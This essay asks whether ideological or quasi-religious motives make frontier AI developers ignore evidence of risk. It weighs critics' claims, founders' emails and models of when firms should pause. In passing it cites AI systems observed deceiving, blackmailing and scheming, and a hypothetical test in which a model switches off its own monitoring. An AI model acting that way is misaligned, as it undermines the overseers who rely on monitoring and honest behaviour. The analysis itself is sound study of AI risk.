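# Do ideological motives make AI developers more or less responsive to evidence of risk?

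## The claim that AI developers act on faith

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are neural networks, which engineers train on enormous amounts of data instead of writing line by line. Even the developers therefore learn much of what a model can do, and what it does wrong, only by trying it out. Opponents and builders agree on this. *The Race to AGI*, from the campaign group ControlAI, describes modern AIs as "grown", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses the same word in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

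Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's, which the journalist Karen Hao quotes in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a cruder test, under which AGI exists once AI can create $100 billion in profits, according to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) documents disputes among researchers about the motives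 behind claims about AGI and the scientific standing of those claims. A charge that developers have "faith in AGI" can therefore be no clearer than the definition of AGI it uses.

The worry about catastrophe starts from the same picture. An AI that could do everything a person does at a computer could also do AI research, and so help build its successors. Those might soon be far more capable than any human, and people might be unable to control them. Amodei lists this danger along with terrorists using AI to cause mass destruction, a dictator or a company using it to seize power, mass unemployment, and the side effects of very fast change. AI developers are among those raising the alarm. In 2023 most of the major figures in AI theory and development signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics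 and nuclear war.

Some AI developers keep building a technology that they themselves say might end the world. A number of critics think money alone doesn't explain this, and say the developers are acting on something closer to religious conviction.

### What the critics mean by faith

Hao has probably done the most to spread this claim. She spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019, and for her book *Empire of AI* (2025) she interviewed more than 260 people who worked there or were close to the company. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she calls the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea" and says people trust that if they continue down one particular path, "a kind of AI god" will emerge and solve humanity's problems. Her argument relies on the disputed premise that there are no scientific grounds for expecting AGI.

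Hao's version of the claim differs from others in finding faith on both sides of the industry's main dispute. "Boomers" expect AGI to bring utopia and "doomers" expect it to destroy humanity. She told Democracy Now! that both groups believe AGI is possible and coming soon, and conclude that they should be the ones to control it. She tests this faith by asking believers exactly how AGI would lead to the future they predict. One boomer, a researcher, told her that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". When Hao asked how AGI would feed people who have no food today, the researcher wasn't sure, suggested that it might help the middle class, and then proposed cash payouts but couldn't say which institution would pay them.

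The doomers answered differently. Hao reports that they believe human intelligence is computation, so enough data and computing power will reproduce it; that digital minds will share what they learn without losing information the way human speech does; and that no species has ever ruled over a superior one. She classes this as belief too, but it is an argument, and a person can reject its premises without supposing that whoever holds them has stopped reasoning. The boomer's answers support her case much better than the doomers' do.

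Hao told Big Think that she first took the talk of utopia and doom for rhetoric that served to consolidate power, but changed her mind after meeting people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing their families. She told The Intercept (2026) that others are political actors who use the story to amass power. She can't tell which kind Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is. A 2013 post on his blog fits either reading. In it he quoted a saying that the most successful people build religions, and added that the best way to build one seemed to be to build a company.

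Hao also makes a claim about developers' conduct, which bears more directly on risk. She told Big Think that OpenAI's sense of mission puts "blinkers" on its employees. The word suggests that they cannot see harm, but she explains it by saying that staff come to think the end justifies the means, and someone who accepts a harm for the sake of a great good has seen the harm. She adds that public doubts after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, only made developers "more impervious to critiques". Those doubts were about whether the technology was still advancing, not whether it was dangerous, and developers had decent reasons to dismiss them. By January 2026 Amodei could report that models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that strong engineers were handing over nearly all their coding. Hao also told The Intercept that companies employ or fund most AI researchers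 and censor inconvenient findings. That would be a serious obstacle to learning about risk, but one would expect the same of any company protecting its sales, whether or not it was ideologically motivated.

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of overlapping movements that, they argue, drives the race to AGI. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, from May 2026, describes each movement. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of body, mind and lifespan. Extropianism was a 1990s community that discussed AI and mind uploading when few others did. Singularitarians think it would be good for AI to surpass human intelligence and that people should hasten that moment, and cosmists look forward to merging with machines. Rationalism grew up around LessWrong, a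 web forum for improving one's reasoning, and effective altruism applied a similar approach to charity. Longtermism, which came out of effective altruism, treats influencing the far future as a key moral priority.

Torres, who left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and later became, in their own words, an "ardent apostate", calls the bundle a "secular religion". They say it promises immortality and a paradise without suffering, and they compare the arrival of superhuman AI to the Rapture and freezing the dead for later revival to resurrection. They also point to personal ties. Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and now the best-known advocate of halting AI development, with getting many people interested in AGI and with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers, many of them with links to effective altruism, founded Anthropic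 with money from backers in the same circle.

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle further back, to Anglo-American eugenics, and accuse AGI builders of using the language of safety to evade accountability. Gebru's institute, DAIR, sets out this thesis in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone building AGI holds these views, according to Anuja Jaiswal's summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025).

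Two objections in the Religion News Service article deserve weight. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, calls the framework "highly polemical" and says it leaves out the many strands of AI's history that don't fit. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community, objects to lumping people who want faster AI development together with safety advocates. Marc Andreessen, an investor in the first group, expects AI's effects to be on the scale of the internet's, while many safety advocates expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone immortal. Brennan thinks this disagreement is important but grants that the camps share more than they like to admit.

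Brennan's objection is the more damaging one for anyone who wants to use TESCREAL to predict behaviour. The bundle includes people who would ban the technology and, on Torres's reading, people who would remove every restraint on it. Knowing that a developer belongs to it is therefore almost no help in predicting how they will respond to a bad test result. Nor can we tell from a belief's origins how firmly someone would hold on to it against evidence.

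The third version comes from people whom Hao would count among the faithful. *The Compendium* (2024), by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, argues that AGI threatens human extinction. It blames "well-resourced, ideologically motivated individuals" for starting a corporate race that large technology firms now back. The ideology it describes is the belief that AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first, and that building it is the great task of the age. Leahy and his colleagues do not count the expectation of AGI as ideology, since they share it. Hao uses similar words, but for her the article of faith is that AGI is coming.

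Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, filled in the picture in November 2024, in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. He sorts the builders into five overlapping groups:

- utopists, who think that they are the good guys and can use AGI to bring about an ideal world (he puts Anthropic and many people at OpenAI here)
- big technology companies, which want power and may or may not believe the rest
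- accelerationists, for whom new technology is good by definition
- zealots, a small group who would welcome AI replacing humanity
- opportunists, who were in blockchain before this

Leahy says the race has a "very deep ideological, even religious aspect", and that a hard-nosed Wall Street analyst could not have made sense of it before the recent hype. Unlike most of the other critics, he explains how the belief is supposed to alter behaviour. In his account, believers think utopia is so good that it "justifies anything" that brings it closer. ControlAI adds that utopists cut corners on safety because they fear the wrong people will get there first. Leahy thinks that if AGI were far off, it would be safer to have big technology firms in charge, because he finds them worse but more predictable than the utopists.

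This is a real, testable mechanism. Leahy supports it mostly by analogy to utopian movements and to FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange with ties to effective altruism. He also describes a second process that doesn't require anyone to be zealous. People who worry enough about AGI to refuse to build it leave the companies or never join, so those who remain are less worried, much as someone deeply worried about the climate wouldn't end up running an oil company. If this selection effect is strong, a workforce can seem blinded by faith only because the more worried people went elsewhere.

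### The same charge inside the industry

AI executives also use this language about other people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to avoid "doomerism", which he defines as believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. In his account, they sounded like religion or science fiction and "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that ...". He names none of them, which makes the charge hard to check. He also argues against people who think that AI will simply do as it is told, citing deception, blackmail and scheming that researchers have seen in AI systems. He allows for much stronger measures if stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" appears.

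In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of Amodei's essay but objected strongly to the term "quasi-religious". He argues that it is an ad hominem that lowers the standing of anyone more worried than Amodei without answering their arguments. He sees more religion among enthusiasts such as Andreessen, who calls AI the "Philosopher's Stone", and finds the label odd coming from the head of a company named Anthropic. He also quotes Harlan Stewart, who says the industry habitually dismisses critics' arguments as theoretical, defines "empirical evidence" so narrowly that the only option left is to push ahead and see, and then demands definitive proof of disaster before it will change course.

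Behind the name-calling, Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about what counts as evidence. Amodei has spent more than a decade watching tidy predictions about AI systems fail, and he gives little weight to reasoning from first principles about machines that do not exist yet. Mowshowitz thinks a sound argument about likely consequences is a reason to act now, and that waiting for a demonstration may mean acting too late. Each can sincerely accuse the other of ignoring evidence, and calling either of them "religious" doesn't help decide who is right.

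*OpenAI's Altman* (Ben Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 post in which Altman objected to people who "ascribe religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models" and called this "a real safety issue". His apparent target was Anthropic, after the *New York Times* reported that its co-founder Christopher Olah had been meeting religious leaders about the possible consciousness of models and about how to give them morals. Altman's complaint concerns the authority that people might grant to a machine, so the post is not evidence for or against the claim that the people who build the machine hold a faith about the future.

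### Two questions

The claim that AI developers act on faith raises two questions. The first is whether they are ideologically motivated, meaning that a shared picture of what AI will do to the world drives them and would still do so if they lost their pay and status. The second is whether such a motive changes how they treat evidence of risk. Most of the critics' material (the interviews, the family tree of movements, the five groups) addresses the first question. The critics mostly assume that the motive distorts how people handle evidence.

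Leahy compares the AI companies to tobacco and oil firms, which stalled regulators by calling for one more study. Tobacco companies obscured the evidence this way without any utopian aim, so finding the same conduct at an AI company does not show that ideology caused it.

Hao told Big Think that the doomers at OpenAI led the 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that the company considered too dangerous to release, because they wanted time to make it safer. Then an open-source version appeared, no catastrophe followed, and by her account both factions shifted their views a little. The people with the most alarming beliefs had insisted on caution, and they gave some ground when the evidence went against them. This is one case about a weak model, and outside pressure may explain part of the shift. But Hao thinks these people's beliefs are baseless, so she has no motive to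 flatter them.

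## Telling ideological motives from interests and ordinary beliefs

An engineer may be quite sure that AI models will keep getting more capable as companies train them on more computing power. That forecast alone doesn't commit her to working on AI. She has an ideological motive if she concludes, from a picture of the future she shares with others, that she has a duty to help build AI, steer it or stop it, even without pay or status. This definition covers campaigners who believe they have a duty to fight AI as well as researchers who believe they have a duty to build it. It applies whether or not their picture of the future is true and whether or not they have good reasons for it.

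Forecasts about AI often come with a sense of duty to act on them. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that the company became convinced around 2017 that computing power drives progress, after larger experiments had succeeded in several research projects. This was a strong but ordinary belief, since it came from experiments and other experiments could have overturned it. OpenAI then sought far more computing power than it had planned for because, Pachocki says, it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". Whether that decision was ideological depends on what else the people involved stood to gain.

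Sometimes commercial interest is enough to explain a developer's decision. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission made many of the founders' emails and notes public. In one from October 2022, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small language model before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Any established company might reason this way about a product.

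Mission statements are poor evidence of motive, because companies use them to recruit. Hao told Democracy Now! that Altman gave OpenAI a compelling mission because it started late and could not match Google's money. The founders' emails partly support her. Three days before the launch in December 2015, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". Weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote that sharing all of OpenAI's science was the right policy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", but that it could share less as AGI came closer. But a mission attracts only people who care about it, so even if the founders were cynical, their success in hiring suggests that many of their recruits believed in the mission.

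### What developers say drives them

Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley's AI circles, has asked researchers at frontier AI companies why they build something they fear. She spoke to friends, acquaintances and strangers off the record for about an hour each, and described the conversations in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. She gives no counts, so her account is better evidence that a motive exists than of how common it is. She says almost all the researchers had no idea what to tell an ordinary 17-year-old about preparing for the future. She also says it is not unusual for researchers at these companies to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%.

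She thinks the most common answer is that the benefits will be worth the risk. These researchers hope for an end to disease and perhaps to death, for very cheap goods, and for a life of leisure on a public income. Many also believe that AGI is coming whatever they do, because if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. Sun found a similar fatalism among ordinary people in China who saw no choice but to go along with AI. Believing that AGI is inevitable removes a reason not to build it, but people still need some other motive to build it.

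For some people that other motive is fear of being left behind. Young workers told Sun that they wanted jobs at AI companies to avoid the "permanent underclass", meaning people who own no part of AI and have nothing to bargain with once machines do the work. She grants that the phrase is partly an edgy joke and that few people take it literally. Still, a friend of hers at Berkeley reported that about half of her doctoral cohort had decided to finish early and join AI companies.

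A smaller group does not care whether humans stay in charge, or would prefer that they did not. One man at a conference told Sun he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. Another prominent figure was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. The best-known example comes from Musk, who testified in court in April 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had once called him "specieist" (prejudiced in favour of his own species). Musk traced the founding of OpenAI to that insult, Fortune (2026) reported. His testimony is a rival's memory of a private remark, so it is weak evidence about Page.

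Other people join because they are afraid of AI. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was going to OpenAI. He had recently written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone. According to *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026), he wants to use the verification methods of mathematics to make AI safer. The case for taking part is strong for people who do that kind of work, but weaker for those who make models more capable. Sun describes people who combine this case with a wish to secure their own share of the money.

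### Taking away the money, then the belief

Two thought experiments help to distinguish these motives. In the money test, a developer earns a modest salary, owns no shares and wins no admiration for the job. In the belief test, the pay is unchanged, but the developer comes to see AI as an ordinary technology, about as important as the spreadsheet. The question in each case is whether the developer would stay.

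| Without the money | Without the belief | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Leaves | Ideological |
| Leaves | Stays | Interest |
| Leaves | Leaves | An interest that depends on the belief |
| Stays | Stays | Something else, such as curiosity |

The people who fear falling into the underclass would leave in both cases. They want financial security, which is an interest, but they look for it at an AI company because of what they think AI will do to everyone else. Sun similarly argues that an ordinary love of money can't explain how much talent is flowing into a few companies. Critics who classify developers as either believers or profiteers will misjudge this group.

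Anyone can say they would work for free, so real cases in which the money or the belief was nearly absent are more useful evidence. In one such case, DeepMind, now Google's AI company, was looking for funds around 2010 with no product or business plan. According to Sun, venture capitalists turned it down until Luke Nosek of the firm Founders Fund, who thought AGI was possible, made a multimillion-dollar bet on it. The investors who refused wanted profit as much as Nosek did, but they didn't share his belief in AGI.

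OpenAI's early pay comes close to a money test, because some people accepted much less than they could have earned elsewhere. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a small amount of stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran. Facebook had verbally offered one of the team about $1.25 million a year. Altman thought the staff were "all motivated by the mission", but he had still raised salaries at the launch to fend off DeepMind, and a recruit on $800,000 at Facebook was hesitating over the pay cut. The test is much harder to run now that companies offer packages of $100 million to lure researchers from one another. Someone who takes such a job may be acting on belief, interest or both.

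The founders' emails are mostly mixed cases. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Musk wrote the following year that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he feared what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes both messages. Neither man was writing for the public, so it is hard to dismiss the fear as advertising. However, Hao told Big Think that the two had an "egotistical motive" from the start, since they wanted to dominate AI in Google's place. The emails can't settle whether she is right, because fear of Google getting AGI and a desire to have it themselves would each have given them a reason to found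 OpenAI.

Brockman's journal is the most damaging evidence that any founder was motivated by money. In an entry that most press reports date to 2017, he considered whether to accept Musk as leader and wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer read this out at the trial in May 2026. Brockman confirmed there that his stake was worth roughly $30 billion and that he had never made a promised $100,000 donation, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026). He also testified that his finances still come second to the mission, *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reported.

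The entry proves that Brockman had an interest, but the notes also contain signs of a belief. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds longer extracts from November 2017, in which Brockman ranked his and Sutskever's options in this order: a for-profit company under suitable control, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and leaving to start something of their own. A nonprofit would have given them no shares, so its second place suggests that they would have gone on without shares as long as they could buy enough computers. Sutskever had told Musk that summer that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. However, OpenAI chose these extracts to defend itself, and Brockman gave up nothing by ranking the options privately.

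The same notes include Brockman's remark that if he and Sutskever said they were committed to the nonprofit and switched three months later, "it was a lie". The remark is highly relevant to his honesty but has little bearing on whether he believed in AGI, because sincere believers can also deceive people.

Brockman applied a rough test of belief to Musk. After talking to Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, he wondered why Musk would not put his own fortune into AGI if he thought it would arrive first and "change everything". The question was fair, although Musk had supplied most of the nonprofit's cash. According to the notes, Musk would not give up on Mars. OpenAI says he had asked for majority ownership and spoken of needing $80 billion for a city there. If so, Musk failed the test because he wanted the money for a different mission, not out of greed. The jury never had to decide whose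 account of 2017 was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026).

### How well "quasi-religious" fits

Hao's word "quasi-religious" combines two claims, that AI companies work like religious communities and that their members believe without evidence. The evidence for the first is good. Hao has followed people at OpenAI whose beliefs changed dramatically after they joined, and she blames echo chambers in which everyone they talk to shares the same fervour. Sun agrees that the community is cut off from the public, many of whom don't want to live forever or stop working. The early pay cuts also look like sacrifice.

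Sutskever also made prophecies. In July 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", and that AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions. He thought AGI might follow within about eight years. He was much too optimistic about the dates, but anyone could check his predictions because he had set dates and explained that he expected hardware for these systems to get about ten times faster each year.

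Pachocki tells something like a conversion story. One night in mid-2023, he and a colleague stayed at the office trying to take in the "sobering fact" that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. They were reacting to an experimental result, which showed them that they could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. Medical schools and armies also have jargon, sacrifice and intense shared belief, and nobody infers from this that medicine lacks evidence. Nor do these features settle whether evidence supports the developers' belief.

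Hao's argument for that second claim rests on a premise she stated in May 2025, that "there's no scientific evidence that we can actually develop AGI". That premise was too strong even then. Nobody had demonstrated AGI, and she was right that many scientists had looked down on the term, but there can be evidence that something is possible before anyone has built it. The steady improvement from making models larger was such evidence, even if a reasonable person could have thought the improvement would soon stop.

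The results of 2026 have made the premise untenable. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, each solving a well-known open problem. Some of them settle questions in probability theory that the mathematician Olle Häggström had worked on for years without success (*What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, 2026). In November AI systems, with human guidance, produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still decide what to work on, supply the first strategies and interpret the results.

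OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) have made progress in software work, but they do not yet meet the company's own definition of AGI. In September, OpenAI said that agents handled so much troubleshooting in its research that several teams had stopped holding office hours for it, and that each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning, according to Fortune (2026).

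Pachocki concedes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, which could support a weaker version of Hao's premise. A computer can check a proof, for example, but not whether a government has chosen its policy wisely. The claim that progress in mathematics will extend to most human work is therefore still a forecast, but "faith" is the wrong word for it because a great deal of evidence now supports it.

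An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would support only part of what believers in AGI believe. It would be good evidence that machines can do hard intellectual work, and sooner than most people expected. It would be little evidence that AGI will feed the hungry, the question Hao's boomer had trouble answering, or that it will kill everyone. No mathematical result could show that OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else ought to be the one to build AGI, and that belief is what turns a forecast into an ideological motive.

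Suppose some developers did believe in AGI as a matter of faith, and that belief is coming true. They would have been right without being good judges of evidence, as a gambler can win on a hunch. To distinguish them from people who reasoned well, we would need to know what they predicted beforehand, why, and whether they became less confident when a prediction failed. Sutskever's letter provides the first two. The believers still deserve some credit for being right, because they made a risky prediction that many scientists scorned, and their picture of AI deserves more weight than it did in 2015. The danger is that they take this success as a reason to trust their untested beliefs, such as that they can keep AGI under control.

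Scholars of religion call a belief in an imminent transformation of the whole world millenarian. Many AI developers hold beliefs that fit that description, as do the people who want to ban AGI. Many past predictions of the world's end or perfection have failed, which is a reason to start out sceptical of the next one but doesn't refute it. A physicist who expected in 1940 that a single bomb would destroy a city within a few years would have sounded millenarian too, and would have been right. As with TESCREAL, we also can't predict from the label what a believer will do. Pachocki expects machines to surpass human intelligence within years, but also writes that no company has solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

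## What it means to respond to evidence of risk

A developer who expects AI to transform the world may take a bad test result seriously, while one who sees AI as ordinary software may dismiss it. To judge either response fairly, we need to know how much the result should have changed the developer's beliefs. We also need to know whether the new belief gave them enough reason to act, which depends on what they stood to lose and what others would have done.

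### From evidence to belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance of harm means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, because harm is a quarter as likely as no harm. To take in a piece of evidence, a person multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't:

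odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose engineers give a new model a chance to switch off its own monitoring, and it does so. They estimate that a dangerous model would do this 80% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time, perhaps by misreading an instruction, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Before the test, Company A put the chance of serious harm at 2%, which is odds of about 0.02. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of about 0.08, or a probability of about 7.5%. Company B started at 20%, so its odds rise from 0.25 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

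B's estimate has gone up by 30 percentage points and A's by fewer than six, although both companies gave the result exactly the same weight. The size of a change in percentage points depends heavily on the starting point, so it is a poor measure of open-mindedness. A journalist who relied on it might wrongly conclude that A had dismissed the result. The two companies still disagree a great deal about the danger despite agreeing completely about the test.

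### From belief to action

A company that wants to keep its expected losses low should pause if

p × f × L > C

A company should pause when p × f × L > C, where p is the probability of harm, f is the share of the harm that pausing would avert, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of pausing. The left-hand side is the harm that the company can expect to prevent by pausing. Dividing both sides by f × L gives the action threshold for p, which is C ÷ (f × L).

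Suppose L is 100 and C is 5, in whatever unit the company uses to compare them. If pausing would avert all of the harm, f is 1 and the threshold is 5%. The test moved Company A's estimate from 2% to 7.5%, which is above the threshold, so A pauses. Company B pauses too, but its estimate was 20% before the test, so it should have stopped already. The test gave A a reason to pause and only strengthened B's existing reason, even though it raised B's estimate much more.

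Now suppose B thinks its rivals would build similar models anyway and do nearly all of the same harm. It sets f at 0.08, which raises its threshold to 62.5%. B has just concluded that the probability of serious harm is 50%, so it carries on. It read the evidence correctly and followed the rule, although carrying on at those odds looks terrible from outside.

Company C also starts at 20% and shares B's view of the rivals. It dislikes the test result, finds reasons to doubt it, and treats the likelihood ratio as 1.5. Its estimate rises to about 27%, and it also carries on.

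| Company | Chance of harm before | Likelihood ratio used | Chance of harm after | f | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4 | 7.5% | 1 | 5% | Pauses |
| B, if pausing averts all the harm | 20% | 4 | 50% | 1 | 5% | Pauses |
| B, if rivals would do most of it | 20% | 4 | 50% | 0.08 | 62.5% | Carries on |
| C | 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 0.08 | 62.5% | Carries on |

A single decision will rarely expose motivated reasoning, but a series of decisions might. An outsider who sees B and C both carry on after the same bad result can't tell them apart. C's bias didn't affect that decision, since an honest reading would have left its estimate at 50%, still below its threshold. But the bias would begin to matter if bad results continued. If each result were independent and equally strong, B would reach 80% after the second and stop. C, treating each as having a likelihood ratio of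 1.5, would pass its 62.5% threshold only after the fifth.

The rule is a way to lay out a disagreement, and boards don't have to decide this way. Real companies have options between stopping and carrying on, such as a limited release or extra safeguards, and each option has its own C and f. Some people also refuse on principle to treat human extinction as a large number to multiply by a probability.

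### "If we stop, others will not"

The researchers who told Jasmine Sun that AGI was coming whatever they did were in effect claiming that f is low. In the example, if f falls below 0.05, the threshold rises above 100%, and no evidence of danger could make the company pause, even if its staff read and believed every safety paper.

As a rough benchmark, if three companies each contribute a third of the danger and don't react to one another, f is one third and the threshold is 15%. For f to be as low as 0.08, B has to believe either that it contributes very little of the danger or that its rivals would speed up to fill the gap.

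In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates a threshold of this kind for three companies racing to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Gan works out when a company would accept one more month of delay. The month reduces the company's expected gain by about 0.25% because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5% because the company becomes less likely to win the market, so C is about 2.75%. But the company's delay removes only its own third of the danger, so it accepts the month only if the same delay by all three would remove three times C, or about 8.3%. (Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.) If a common rule slowed all three together, none would lose ground to a rival, and they would accept the month for a 0.25% reduction in danger.

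The 8.3% is illustrative, because Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on making models more capable. The example is useful for showing how a moderate C and a low f multiply each other. In it, racing companies face a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A rule binding all of them cuts that risk to 6%. A company that slowed down alone would reduce the risk by much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

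"Others will not" is also a prediction about people who are making the same prediction about you. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own models improve and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's do. If safety research moves at a fraction g of the maximum speed, the outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

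- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, a permanent race is not stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is a half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk of 0.9 falls between them. If its rival races throughout, a leader earns 0.340 by slowing down and 0.345 by racing, so it races. But two level firms that both kept to the pace of safety research would earn 0.4 each. In this middle range, whether "if we stop, others will not" is true depends on whether the firms believe it. A shared conviction that the race is inevitable could therefore help cause the race, even if no one misjudges the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain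 when firms can hide their most capable models, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival finds out.

The argument that others won't stop is weaker for a leader whose rivals depend on copying it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The risk of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year, and 27% if both pause for a year. The leader's lone pause averts about 64% of the harm, which with B's values for L and C would put the threshold at about 8%. The pause works so well partly because the follower, which gets most of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, needs a year to catch up once the leader halts.

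These numbers also depend on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone when the first country gets through the dangerous period. Under that assumption, a two-year joint pause cuts the risk to 7%. If each country has to get through the period separately, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%. Gan also finds that some one-sided rules raise the global risk, because they slow the leader late, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. For those rules f is negative, and someone who wants to reduce the risk should oppose them. A company that appeals to its rivals should therefore give an estimate of f and the assumptions behind it, because the appeal alone is compatible with almost any value.

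The firms and countries in these models have no ideology. They know exactly how dangerous their work is and care only about their own payoffs, yet some of them still race. So when a real company continues after learning of a risk, that decision alone is weak evidence that ideology kept anyone from recognizing the danger.

### Where ideology can enter

A conviction can affect the calculation through the prior, the probability a developer assigns before seeing the evidence. Someone who puts the chance of harm at exactly zero will never revise that estimate, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, and the same is true of someone certain of doom. Faith in the strict sense would mean this kind of certainty. Evidence can still change a strong conviction that falls short of certainty, but slowly. A developer who starts at one in a thousand would need four independent results as strong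 as the one above to reach 20%.

A conviction can also change how much weight people give evidence, as with Company C, or determine which evidence they look for. Suppose B's engineers search for a dangerous behaviour and find nothing. If their search would have caught it 90% of the time, with no false alarms, B's estimate should fall from 20% to about 2.4%. If the search would have caught it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. A company that has hardly looked can therefore reason correctly from what it finds and still know very little about the danger.

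Ideology can also change f, L and C. The utopianism that Leahy describes would make C very large, because every month of pausing postpones utopia. If C rises from 5 to 60, the company needs to be more than 60% sure of harm before it stops, even with f at 1. The fear that the wrong people will build AGI first lowers f, or makes it negative. A campaigner who counts all future generations among the victims of extinction might raise L from 100 to 10,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.05%. That campaigner would demand a pause after almost any test result, good or bad.

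Fear of a rival can have the same effect on governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They could do this while accepting every warning from scientists.

The critics' charge that ideology makes developers ignore evidence concerns the prior, the weight and the search, while Hao's observation that OpenAI's staff think the end justifies the means is mostly about C. The difference matters because better evidence of danger might change the mind of someone who underrates p, but is much less likely to change that of someone who already accepts the danger and thinks the benefit is worth it.

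### Telling bias from a different starting point

Company C erred by letting its wishes set the likelihood ratio. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, quoted in *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023), similarly defines politically motivated reasoning as weighing evidence according to whether it fits the position of one's group. Such reasoning is hard to detect.

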